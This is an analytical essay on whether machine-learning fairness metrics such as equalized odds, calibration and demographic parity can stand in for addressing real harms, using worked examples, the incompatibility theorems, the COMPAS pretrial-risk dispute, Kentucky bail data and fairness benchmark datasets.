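# Whether Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning Can Substitute for Addressing Substantive Harms

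## What fairness metrics measure and what counts as a substantive harm

Fairness metrics are statistics that compare how a machine learning model treats different groups of people, such as men and women or members of different ethnic groups. These models estimate something a decision-maker does not yet know about a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, a borrower will repay a loan or a patient is ill. Courts, banks, hospitals and public agencies use these estimates to help decide whom to detain, lend to, treat or investigate. To compute a fairness metric, an analyst splits a batch of the model's outputs by group and expresses the difference between the groups as a number.

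Statistical definitions of fairness are older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several such definitions and showed that they could not all be satisfied at once. Interest revived in 2016 with a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts, in which the critics and the developer relied on different metrics. Much research since then has tried to make models score well on such metrics. A good score does not establish that the people the model judges are better off. A substantive harm is a loss in somebody's life, such as detention, refused care, debt or humiliation, and it remains a loss however well the model scores.

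### Four counts and the metrics built on them

The simplest kind of model either flags a person or does not. Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model flagged them and whether the predicted outcome occurred.

| | Model flags the person | Model does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the outcome | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
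| Person does not have the outcome | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

A "positive" outcome can be unwelcome, like a new offence, or welcome, like a repaid loan. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive outcome.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, holds when a model flags or selects the same share of each group, whether or not those decisions are correct. Hiring auditors often express this comparison as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

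The remaining metrics also require data on outcomes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the model wrongly flags, FP / (FP + TN). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the model correctly flags, TP / (TP + FN), and the false negative rate is the share of them it does not flag. The false discovery rate also counts false positives, but as a share of everyone the model flags, FP / (FP + TP). Its complement, the positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct. The false positive share is the number of false positives divided by the size of the whole group.

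The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as a proportion of the people predicted to have the trait, which most of the literature calls the false discovery rate. A defendant who would never reoffend has reason to care about the false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, while a judge reviewing a flagged defendant wants to know the share of flagged defendants who would not reoffend, which is the false discovery rate.

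Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds, which holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each equal across groups. They proposed it partly as a replacement for demographic parity, which they criticized on two grounds. First, a lender can satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the acceptance rates match. Second, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ across groups, although it always satisfies equalized odds.

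Calibration applies to models that produce a score. A score is calibrated when it corresponds to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group, so about 70 per cent of the people who score 0.7 in each group have the outcome. Predictive parity is a similar metric for yes-or-no flags and requires equal positive predictive values across groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once a cut-off is set, because the distribution of scores above the cut-off may differ between groups.

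### A worked example

Suppose a model flags people it predicts will have some outcome, in two groups of 100 people each. The outcome occurs for 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. In each group, the model flags 80 per cent of the people who have the outcome, and 80 per cent of the people it flags have it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positives | 40 | 16 |
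| False negatives | 10 | 4 |
| False positives | 10 | 4 |
| True negatives | 40 | 76 |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False discovery rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |
| False positive share | 10% | 4% |

The model's flags are correct equally often in groups A and B, and it detects the same share of people with the outcome in each. But among people without the outcome, it is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B.

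No one had to build that gap in. Let a group have N people and base rate p, so that pN people have the outcome. The model catches a fraction TPR of them, which gives TPR × pN true positives. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the false positives number TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Divide by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome, and N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

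The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of the outcome in the group, (1 − PPV)/PPV is the number of wrong flags per correct flag, and TPR is the share of true cases caught. The product is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Only the first factor differs between the groups, so the whole gap comes from their base rates.

With the base rates fixed, closing the gap in false positive rates makes another measure worse. If the reliability of a flag stays at 80 per cent and group A's false positive rate falls to 5 per cent, the identity implies that group A's true positive rate falls to 20 per cent, so the model misses 40 of the 50 true cases. If instead the true positive rate stays the same and group B's false positive rate rises to 20 per cent, the model makes 16 wrong flags and 16 right ones in group B, so only half of its flags there are correct. Chouldechova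 sets out the same choices and leans, at least in some cases, towards letting the positive predictive values differ, because the alternatives tend to reduce the disparity in one kind of error by increasing it in the other.

### What the incompatibility results prove

Chouldechova's result applies to models that give yes-or-no flags. If the positive predictive value is the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. This conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if the model never flags anybody wrongly, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. With perfect prediction, the model also misses nobody, so the false negative rate is zero in both groups too.

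Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the counterpart for scores. They set three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score among people with the outcome is the same in both groups, and the average score among people without the outcome is also the same in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

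The example shows why. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of members who have the outcome, which is 50 in group A and 20 in group B. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. The other conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Then 50x + 50y = 50 and 80x + 20y = 20, which simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the scores must separate people with the outcome from people without it perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One of them gives everybody the base rate as a score, which meets every condition but is useless for telling who has the outcome.

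Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can approximately satisfy the conditions only when the data come close to one of the exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as to scores produced by software.

The theorems are limited because they assume fixed base rates and apply every condition to the same outputs. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), as summarised in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), require the scores to be calibrated but only the decisions based on them to have equal error rates, and give the conditions under which suitable scores exist. The 2026 paper itself reports that equal error rates and predictive parity can hold together when people adjust their behaviour to the rule used to judge them. This is consistent with the identity because the base rates can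 then change.

Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the model fails some criterion not on the list, even when base rates are equal. Adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst remaining violation but never brings it to zero. Smola and Smola count as a violation any statistical difference between the groups that some criterion would detect. Many such differences hurt nobody, so I would not read the theorem as a finding about harm.

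### Harm, and two ideas of equality

In a Stanford lecture on fairness, Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021) distinguish allocation harms, where a system unequally extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information, from quality-of-service harms, where it works worse for some people. A quality-of-service harm can become an allocation harm, as when a missed diagnosis leaves a patient without treatment. Other harms involve no decision about the person. For example, Sweeney found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25 per cent more likely to return a result related to an arrest record than searches for white-sounding ones (cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

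How much harm an error does depends on the decision that follows. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives every flagged defendant the longer of two penalties. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If a flag in the example means 30 extra days in jail, people without the outcome serve an average of 6 extra days in group A and 1.5 in group B. If a flag instead means a place in a support programme, the same error rates mean that group A gets more help. The choice of metric therefore depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) matches equal false negative rates to a screening test that triggers a second look, equal false positive rates to detention, and calibration to a clinical score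 that a physician reads against one threshold.

Two ideas of equality underlie these choices. Formal equality means treating like cases alike at a single point of decision. It does not settle which metric to use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the COMPAS dispute can appeal to it, because they disagree about what makes two cases alike. Substantive equality concerns people's actual standing and outcomes, including the circumstances that shaped their position before the decision and how the decision affects them. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) illustrates the difference with college admissions. A college that judges every applicant accurately on grades and test scores satisfies formal equality, but if Black applicants had worse schooling, the same procedure perpetuates that inequality.

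Green's strongest case is the perfect risk score, the exception that allows equalized odds and calibration to hold together. In the example, it would flag exactly 50 people in group A and 20 in group B. If everyone flagged is jailed, half of group A would be in jail, compared with a fifth of group B. Pretrial detention takes away people's freedom, makes conviction more likely and reduces their later employment. Green argues that past and present discrimination produced the higher measured risk among Black Americans, so using an accurate score punishes them for the effects of that discrimination.

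Not everyone accepts that this makes the score unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hedden holds that, of the statistical criteria, fairness requires only calibration within groups. He argues from an invented case in which the groups are people in room A and people in room B, with no history. Lazar and Stone reply that background injustice gives reasons to care about a model's performance that are absent from such abstract cases. The two sides disagree about whether a difference in base rates is a neutral fact for the model to reflect or part of the injustice.

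Some metrics register the disparity that remains even when predictions are perfect. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, recommend "bias-transforming" metrics for achieving substantive equality under European Union law. They contrast these with "bias-preserving" metrics, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. Demographic parity would expose the gap between 50 and 20 per cent. But a court could close that gap by detaining 35 people from each group, which means releasing 15 people in group A who would offend and jailing 15 in group B who would not. The court would still jail 70 people, and the conditions that produced the base rates would not change. Green wants reformers to work on those conditions, and on how much a bad score harms the person who receives it.

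### Diagnosis, constraint and substitute

People often conflate three claims about fairness metrics: that a metric can diagnose a problem, that it can constrain a model, and that meeting it can replace other remedies.

The claim that fairness metrics are useful as diagnostics has the best support. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), two of whom helped prove the incompatibility theorem for scores, regard formal definitions of fairness primarily as diagnostics in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) similarly treats them as measures of particular kinds of unfairness and warns that satisfying them does not guarantee fairness.

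A diagnosis based on fairness metrics can still be wrong. Most metrics rely on a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model predicts, and the record may be poor. Chouldechova notes that recidivism data contain only the offences that come to light, and cites statistics in which American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Estimates for small groups are also noisy. If 4 of 80 people are wrongly flagged, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 12 per cent. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) shows that audits of small subgroups often report violations that are essentially noise. He adds that equal selection rates can hide unequal treatment when a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and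 When They Harm* (2026) describes hiring research in which Sariola and colleagues resampled data to equalise base rates and appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, although audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10 per cent.

Developers can use a metric as a constraint by adjusting the model until it passes. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this without retraining it, by setting different decision thresholds for different groups, with some randomness where necessary. If their method is applied only to the yes-or-no flags in the example, and makes as few errors as possible, it leaves group A's flags unchanged. In group B it clears 4 per cent of the flagged people at random and flags 16 per cent of the others at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent, which satisfies equalized odds. But 12 more people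 in group B are now wrongly flagged, and nobody in group A has benefited. Critics call this levelling down. Hardt and colleagues answer that under the constraint, poor classification hurts the decision-maker, who can respond by collecting better data and improving the model for the group it serves badly. That is a prediction about how institutions behave, since the adjustment itself improves neither the data nor the model.

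The claim that a metric can replace other remedies is much stronger, because it implies that an organisation that has closed the gap need not also change its policy or the conditions its applicants come from. Abebe and colleagues warn that equalising college offers across groups might become a less ambitious substitute for improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods, and that a fairer selection step in hiring might mask a hostile workplace. They point to the four-fifths rule in American employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of another group's as strong evidence of discrimination. The rule began as a diagnostic guideline and became a target that some practitioners enforce strictly while neglecting other forms of bias. They also observe that measuring a problem precisely does not by itself remedy it, citing homelessness and mass incarceration, whose extent is well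 known. Because no theorem settles whether substitution works, the evidence has to come from cases where somebody measured or met a metric, and from what then happened to the people concerned.

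## Pretrial risk scores and the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is commercial software that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, since renamed Equivant, developed it. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica that started the dispute, reports that the software uses 137 items from a questionnaire and criminal records. Defendants answer questions such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of their friends take drugs. No item asks about race, and Northpointe does not publish the formula. Scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

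Courts use the scores at several stages. In Broward County, Florida, the sheriff's office adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve crowded jails without building another one. Staff score nearly everyone soon after arrest, and judges see the scores when they decide whom to release before trial. In Wisconsin, officials attached the scores to the confidential reports judges read before sentencing. Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools there, had a plea deal for a year in county jail. After seeing his high violence score, the judge threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Northpointe's co-founder later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given that sentence originally without the score.

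In Broward, the link between a score and time in jail is harder to establish. The judge who oversaw most release hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. He had raised bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each for two teenagers who took a child's bicycle and scooter, and they spent two nights in jail. COMPAS had rated one high risk and the other medium, but the judge could not recall whether the scores affected his decision. Across the county, people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial. ProPublica acknowledged that poverty might explain this, since poorer defendants may have both higher scores and more trouble paying bond.

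### ProPublica's analysis and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count, but misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence did. To calculate error rates, they used 7,214 people with two years of records and treated every medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending.

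| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% (1,901 of 3,696) | 39% (966 of 2,454) |
| False positive rate | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score.

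In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong statistics. It said that the error rates did not account for the difference in base rates, and that the scores were equally accurate for both groups. Positive predictive value, the measure that matters most to a judge, differs by only four percentage points between the two groups.

ProPublica answered that defendants and judges have different interests. The statistician Andrew Gelman told its reporters that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's. In the same reply, ProPublica confused the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. It described the 45 per cent as a share of "black, higher risk defendants", but the share of those defendants who did not reoffend was 37 per cent, slightly lower than for white defendants rated higher risk.

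The identity from the previous section shows how much of the gap base rates explain. The odds of rearrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, which alone would make the Black false positive rate 1.63 times the white one. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, 72 per cent against 52 per cent, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38. Its flags were slightly more reliable for Black defendants, which multiplies it by 0.85. The product is the observed ratio of 1.91. So Northpointe was right that different base rates widen the gap between the false positive rates, but the size of the gap also depends on the other two factors and on the cut-off. When ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, the Black false positive rate was three times the white one.

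Both sides quoted correct figures from the same table, and the incompatibility results imply that no realistic score could have met both sides' fairness criteria. However, when ProPublica checked 400 randomly chosen cases, it found that 3.75 per cent matched a score to the wrong criminal record. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified another mistake, in how ProPublica built its two-year files. Another reanalysis, *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, disputes some of ProPublica's claims about the hidden COMPAS formula. It also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, an error that can lead to years in prison for a defendant. If such mistakes were equally common in both groups, comparing the groups' error rates would not reveal them.

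### Narayanan's question

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity.

In the Broward data, if the Black false positive rate had matched the white one, COMPAS would have wrongly flagged about 421 Black defendants, 384 fewer than it did. That is a large improvement, but 770 people in the two groups would still have had a medium or high score and no later arrest. Wrongly flagging another 318 white defendants would also have made the rates match. A metric that measures only the difference between the groups' rates would give the same result in both cases.

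Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, lists objections to pretrial detention that would remain in either case. A court that jails people for what they might do arguably fails to respect them as responsible agents. Defendants cannot easily challenge a score they do not understand. Detention also harms families and neighbours, especially in communities that have already lost many members to prison. And a risk score may make a bad system tolerable enough to delay deeper reform, although Narayanan concedes that this is hard to test. He argues that the focus on racial disparity has drawn attention away from the separate question of whether preventive detention is legitimate, though he does not conclude that it is always wrong.

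In *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, Stevenson and Cox (2026) trace risk assessment to eugenics and argue that preventive detention continues that tradition under new terminology. This history is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show how the tools affect defendants now.

Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, which includes the institution, its officials, the people they judge and the society around them. The "category error" in his title is attributing fairness to an algorithm. An algorithm has statistical properties, such as its false positive rate, but these are at best loosely connected to what happens to people. He links the error to what Selbst and colleagues (2019) call the "framing trap", in which researchers set aside an algorithm's social and organisational setting to get a clean technical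 problem. In Broward, the technical problem consists of a defendant's answers, a score and any later arrest, but leaves out the bond the judge sets and whether the defendant can find $1,000.

The phrase "category error" overstates the case. Even if a component cannot itself be unjust, it can contribute to an unjust system, and measuring it can help show how. Narayanan seems to accept this. He recalls that his textbook with Barocas and Hardt called equal error rates a meaningful metric, and treated all fairness metrics as at best diagnostics that might alert people to discrimination in the wider system. The textbook rejected using these metrics as constraints that a model must satisfy.

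### Green's alternative to a fairer score

If fairness belongs to the whole system, reformers need a way to decide what to change in it, and Green offers one. He uses "formal algorithmic fairness" for the approach that examines only the inputs and outputs of a single decision. Its adherents respond to the incompatibility results either by choosing one metric, as Northpointe's defenders did, or by trying to balance several. Either way, the court can still only release or detain the defendant.

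Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the difference between groups reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If so, they look for changes to what comes before or after the decision. They ask whether an algorithm would help only after those two steps.

Addressing the substantive harms of pretrial detention means reducing the risk of crime in Black communities through better access to education, welfare and housing, and decriminalising behaviour that legislators originally criminalised to subjugate minorities. It also means making a high risk score less damaging. Green points to several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. Courts could also respond to high risk with practical support,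 which in some existing programmes has improved defendants' well-being and lowered their risk. Algorithms would play a smaller part, for example by directing that support or helping states to clear old criminal records.

Improving schools and housing takes years, but a judge has to decide about a defendant today. Green's proposals for the decision itself are more immediate. If the law rules out detention for most minor charges, the judge needs no score in those cases. For serious charges, someone still has to judge how dangerous a defendant is, and Green says less about how to do that well. He does question how much detention improves safety, citing Dobbie and colleagues (2018), who found that detention reduces defendants' crime in the short term but increases it later, with no net effect.

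Green still sees a role for fairness metrics. He considers the formal methods appropriate where a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy. He also lists ProPublica's analysis among the algorithmic evaluations that could help justify structural reform by exposing the false promises of risk assessment.

### What judges did with the scores in Kentucky

Much of this argument concerns what scores would do if courts followed them. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied their actual use in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found "virtually no evidence" on how they affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities. She examined Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision, and used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the change. Judges set bail differently after the law, but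 the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Releases rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Stevenson traced the difference to geography rather than to bias in the score. Leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

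For example, suppose a rural county has 90 white and 10 Black defendants, and an urban county has 50 of each. After the reform, the release rate rises by 10 percentage points for everyone in the rural county and by 2 points for everyone in the urban one. Across both counties, 10 more of the 140 white defendants are released, a gain of about 7 points, but only 2 more of the 60 Black defendants are released, a gain of about 3 points. No judge has treated Black and white defendants differently, and the result would be the same if the score had satisfied every fairness metric.

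This is the best evidence for Narayanan's claim that a score's statistics are weakly connected to outcomes. An audit of the Kentucky tool could not have found the problem, because it arose after the tool had produced its scores. Stevenson still found it by comparing groups, but she compared their release rates instead of the score's errors, and then broke the comparison down by county. Her study supports measuring disparities in what happens to people and investigating their causes before choosing a remedy.

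Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and concluded that the effects of risk assessment depend crucially on how judges use it. Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, ask why decision-makers so often fail to use the tools consistently. Judges sometimes depart from a score on moral grounds. In ProPublica's regression, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, but many judges regard youth as a reason for leniency. Narayanan cites later work by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges overrode risk assessments for such reasons. Overrides can also improve predictions, though perhaps not often. In Angelova and colleagues (2023), which Narayanan also cites, only 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

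### How much risk would justify detention

Even a judge who follows a score has to choose the risk threshold at which to detain someone. Fairness metrics compare the errors that a threshold produces in different groups, but they do not determine where it should be. Choosing a threshold requires weighing a defendant's time in jail against the harm to a possible victim.

Stevenson and Mayson (2022), whose work Narayanan describes, tried to measure the harms of crime and detention on one scale. They asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays a grave harm. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that detention is justified only if a person poses "an extremely high risk of serious crime", and that no existing tool can identify such people.

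If people consider a month in jail as bad as being assaulted, then jailing someone for a month prevents more harm than it causes only if that person would otherwise commit more than one such assault in that time. ProPublica's data suggest that COMPAS falls far short of identifying such people. Only 20 per cent of those it predicted would commit a violent crime did so within two years, which is a little under 1 per cent a month if the risk is spread evenly. At that rate, a court would have to jail more than 100 of these people for a month to prevent one recorded violent crime.

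That estimate is rough. A stricter cut-off would select a more dangerous group, and some violent crimes never appear in the records. Survey respondents also chose between imagined events, and someone who has never been in jail may misjudge what it is like. Critics may also reject trading one person's liberty against another's safety in this way. But the conclusion would have to be far off for detention on a medium COMPAS score to be defensible, and equalising the error rates between Black and white defendants would not change that.

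### The case for prediction and measurement

Defenders of risk scores can point out that judges also predict, often badly, and that nobody can inspect how they do it either. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, compared judges' bail decisions with those a machine learning model would have made. In one simulation, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. The simulated policies could reduce racial disparities at the same time. According to Narayanan, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that better prediction would improve on judges' current decisions however society chooses to balance crime against detention.

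If a court achieved the larger cut in jailing, about 42 of every 100 people it now detains would go home. That would reduce substantive harm more than any change in the metric alone could. It would also undermine the assumption that a court must give up safety or accuracy to reduce racial disparities. Judges' current decisions may be poor enough that all three could improve together.

The result is still a simulation, because researchers can only estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. A simulated policy also takes effect exactly as its designers intend, whereas Kentucky's judges changed their practice only slightly and then drifted back. The two studies are compatible, since the simulation estimates what accurate predictions could achieve and the Kentucky study measures the effect of a particular reform. ProPublica reports that in 2014 judges in Virginia used a risk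 tool to send nearly half of non-violent felony defendants to alternatives to prison, and that the state's prison population has grown much more slowly since 2005 than in the decade before. These figures are somewhat encouraging, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much the tool contributed.

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, defends fairness as a goal for algorithms themselves. Her chapter "Can We Make Algorithms Fair?" appears beside Narayanan's in the 2026 collection *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. According to the introduction by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, she argues that making algorithms fair is morally important even though no system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". The two positions are closer than the pairing suggests, since neither author expects a model to pass a final test of fairness.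 On Mitchell's view, developers can still have good reason to make an algorithm less unfair, even if they can never make it fully fair. Narayanan would first ask whether the institution should be making this kind of decision, and how.

Measurement also has political value. Before 2016, few people had checked risk scores for racial bias. New York State began using COMPAS for people on probation in 2001, but its 2012 evaluation of more than 16,000 cases did not examine racial differences. Researchers at Florida State University tested the Broward scores in 2010 and found them equally accurate across races, but did not check whether the errors ran in different directions. In 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study bias in risk scores, but it did not.

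ProPublica's comparison of two percentages drew public attention to the issue. A commentary in the AI Incident Database disputes ProPublica's reasoning but acknowledges that the investigation received considerable media attention and that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it in a decision limiting the use of risk assessments. Narayanan credits the fairness movement with turning the idea that algorithms can be biased from a fringe view into a near-consensus within a few years. He also gives examples of institutions that responded to public scrutiny, including a British police force that changed its risk tool because of concern that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. People had complained about unjust detention in general for decades, but those complaints probably would not have drawn the same attention to these tools.

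### Useless or only insufficient

The critics show that fairness metrics are insufficient for judging pretrial detention. Hanna (2021), in *Serving Two Masters*, makes the harsher claim that fairness has become a "red herring" in debates about AI ethics. Her analogy is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case against school segregation, which secured a process for desegregation, but many mostly Black schools still did not provide an adequate education. The analogy supports the claim that fairness is insufficient better than the claim that it is irrelevant, because the failure of those schools does not show that segregation was unimportant or not worth measuring.

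The harsher claim would be more convincing if work on metrics had displaced efforts to limit detention. Narayanan believes that the fairness frame came to dominate, and the volume of research on COMPAS's error rates supports him. No one knows whether reformers would otherwise have achieved more. In the Broward case, the metric revealed a real difference in who was harmed by wrong predictions, but it was a mistake to expect it to settle whether the county should be detaining people on such weak predictions at all.

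## COMPAS, Adult and census data as benchmarks for fairness algorithms

ProPublica published the Broward County records behind its investigation of COMPAS, and computer scientists soon began using them to test algorithms meant to make models fairer in lending and hiring as well as in courts. The records became a benchmark, a fixed dataset on which researchers compare methods by a fixed metric. So did Adult, a table of American incomes from the 1990s. Hundreds of papers have used one or both. Whether a better score on these datasets is evidence of fairer decisions depends on what the datasets record and on whether researchers compared the algorithms properly.

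### How researchers build and test a fairness algorithm

A typical experiment begins with a table in which each row describes a person. One column holds the target variable, such as a new arrest or an income above $50,000, another holds race or sex, and the rest are the features used for prediction. The researchers set some rows aside for testing, train an ordinary model on the others, and measure its accuracy and the gap between groups on the test rows. They then train again with their own method, usually at several strengths, and plot each model's accuracy against its gap. The models that no other model beats on both measures form the Pareto frontier. Researchers claim progress when their method's frontier lies beyond earlier ones, meaning that it loses less accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

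Preprocessing methods change the data before training. Zemel and colleagues popularised this approach in 2013 with learned fair representations (LFR). Their algorithm replaces each person's features with new numbers meant to preserve as much of the original information as possible while making the groups hard to tell apart. An ordinary model then trains on the new numbers. A simpler tool, the correlation remover, subtracts the part of each feature that can be predicted from a person's group.

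In-training methods, which most researchers call inprocessing, leave the data alone and change the training objective. In the exponentiated gradient method of Agarwal and colleagues (2018), the algorithm trains a model, measures how far it violates the fairness constraint, gives more weight to the errors behind the violation, and trains again. After many rounds, the result is a random mixture of the trained models.

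Hardt and colleagues' 2016 approach, postprocessing, gives each group its own threshold on a trained model's scores. The analyst records each group's true and false positive rates at every possible threshold, then searches for the combination of thresholds that makes the fewest errors while keeping the groups' rates equal, or within a chosen distance of each other.

### What the standard tables record

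In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles on algorithmic fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81, and German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, in 35. More than 100 datasets appeared only once. According to Fabris and colleagues, the main merit of the three most used datasets is that they come from real human processes, record protected attributes and have different base rates across groups. That is enough to demonstrate an algorithm, but Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards any broad claim about the real world based on them.

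In the German Credit dataset, one code in the column for sex and marital status covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced. Researchers therefore cannot reliably tell an applicant's sex or use the dataset to compare men and women. Some kept publishing such comparisons after a 2019 report explained the mistake.

The COMPAS file measures reoffending, an outcome courts care about, only indirectly. Bao, Zhou and colleagues object in *It's COMPASlicated* that the target variable is a new arrest, which is a poor stand-in for a new crime. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so people who commit the same offence can have different chances of arrest, and these differences are related to race. If police miss more white offenders, some of the white defendants whom researchers count as false positives did reoffend. An algorithm can then equalise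 error rates in the file while the true rates remain unequal. The features have the same weakness. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans who thought one could learn a good deal about a white man from three past arrests, but little about a Black man, because police arrested Black men all the time for trivial things.

The file's two-year follow-up also includes arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, when the risk was no longer a pretrial one. Some researchers seem not to have considered what the labels mean. While reviewing papers for leading conferences, one of Bao's co-authors several times saw experiments that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, because the file codes it as "positive". Bao and colleagues advise researchers to use well-designed simulations instead of criminal justice data as a generic test.

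An error that Barenstein found in ProPublica's two-year file gave researchers wrong numbers when they tested calibration or predictive parity, but it barely affected tests of equalized odds. The file should have contained only people whom ProPublica could follow for two years, but it also included people who entered too late for that if they had been arrested again. This added 998 people and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The false positive rate did not change, because it counts only people without a new arrest, and the false negative rate barely moved. But the error made flags look more reliable than they were. If it inflated recidivism among Black and white defendants in the same proportion, correcting it lowers the share of flagged defendants in the two groups combined who reoffended from 62 per cent to about 53.

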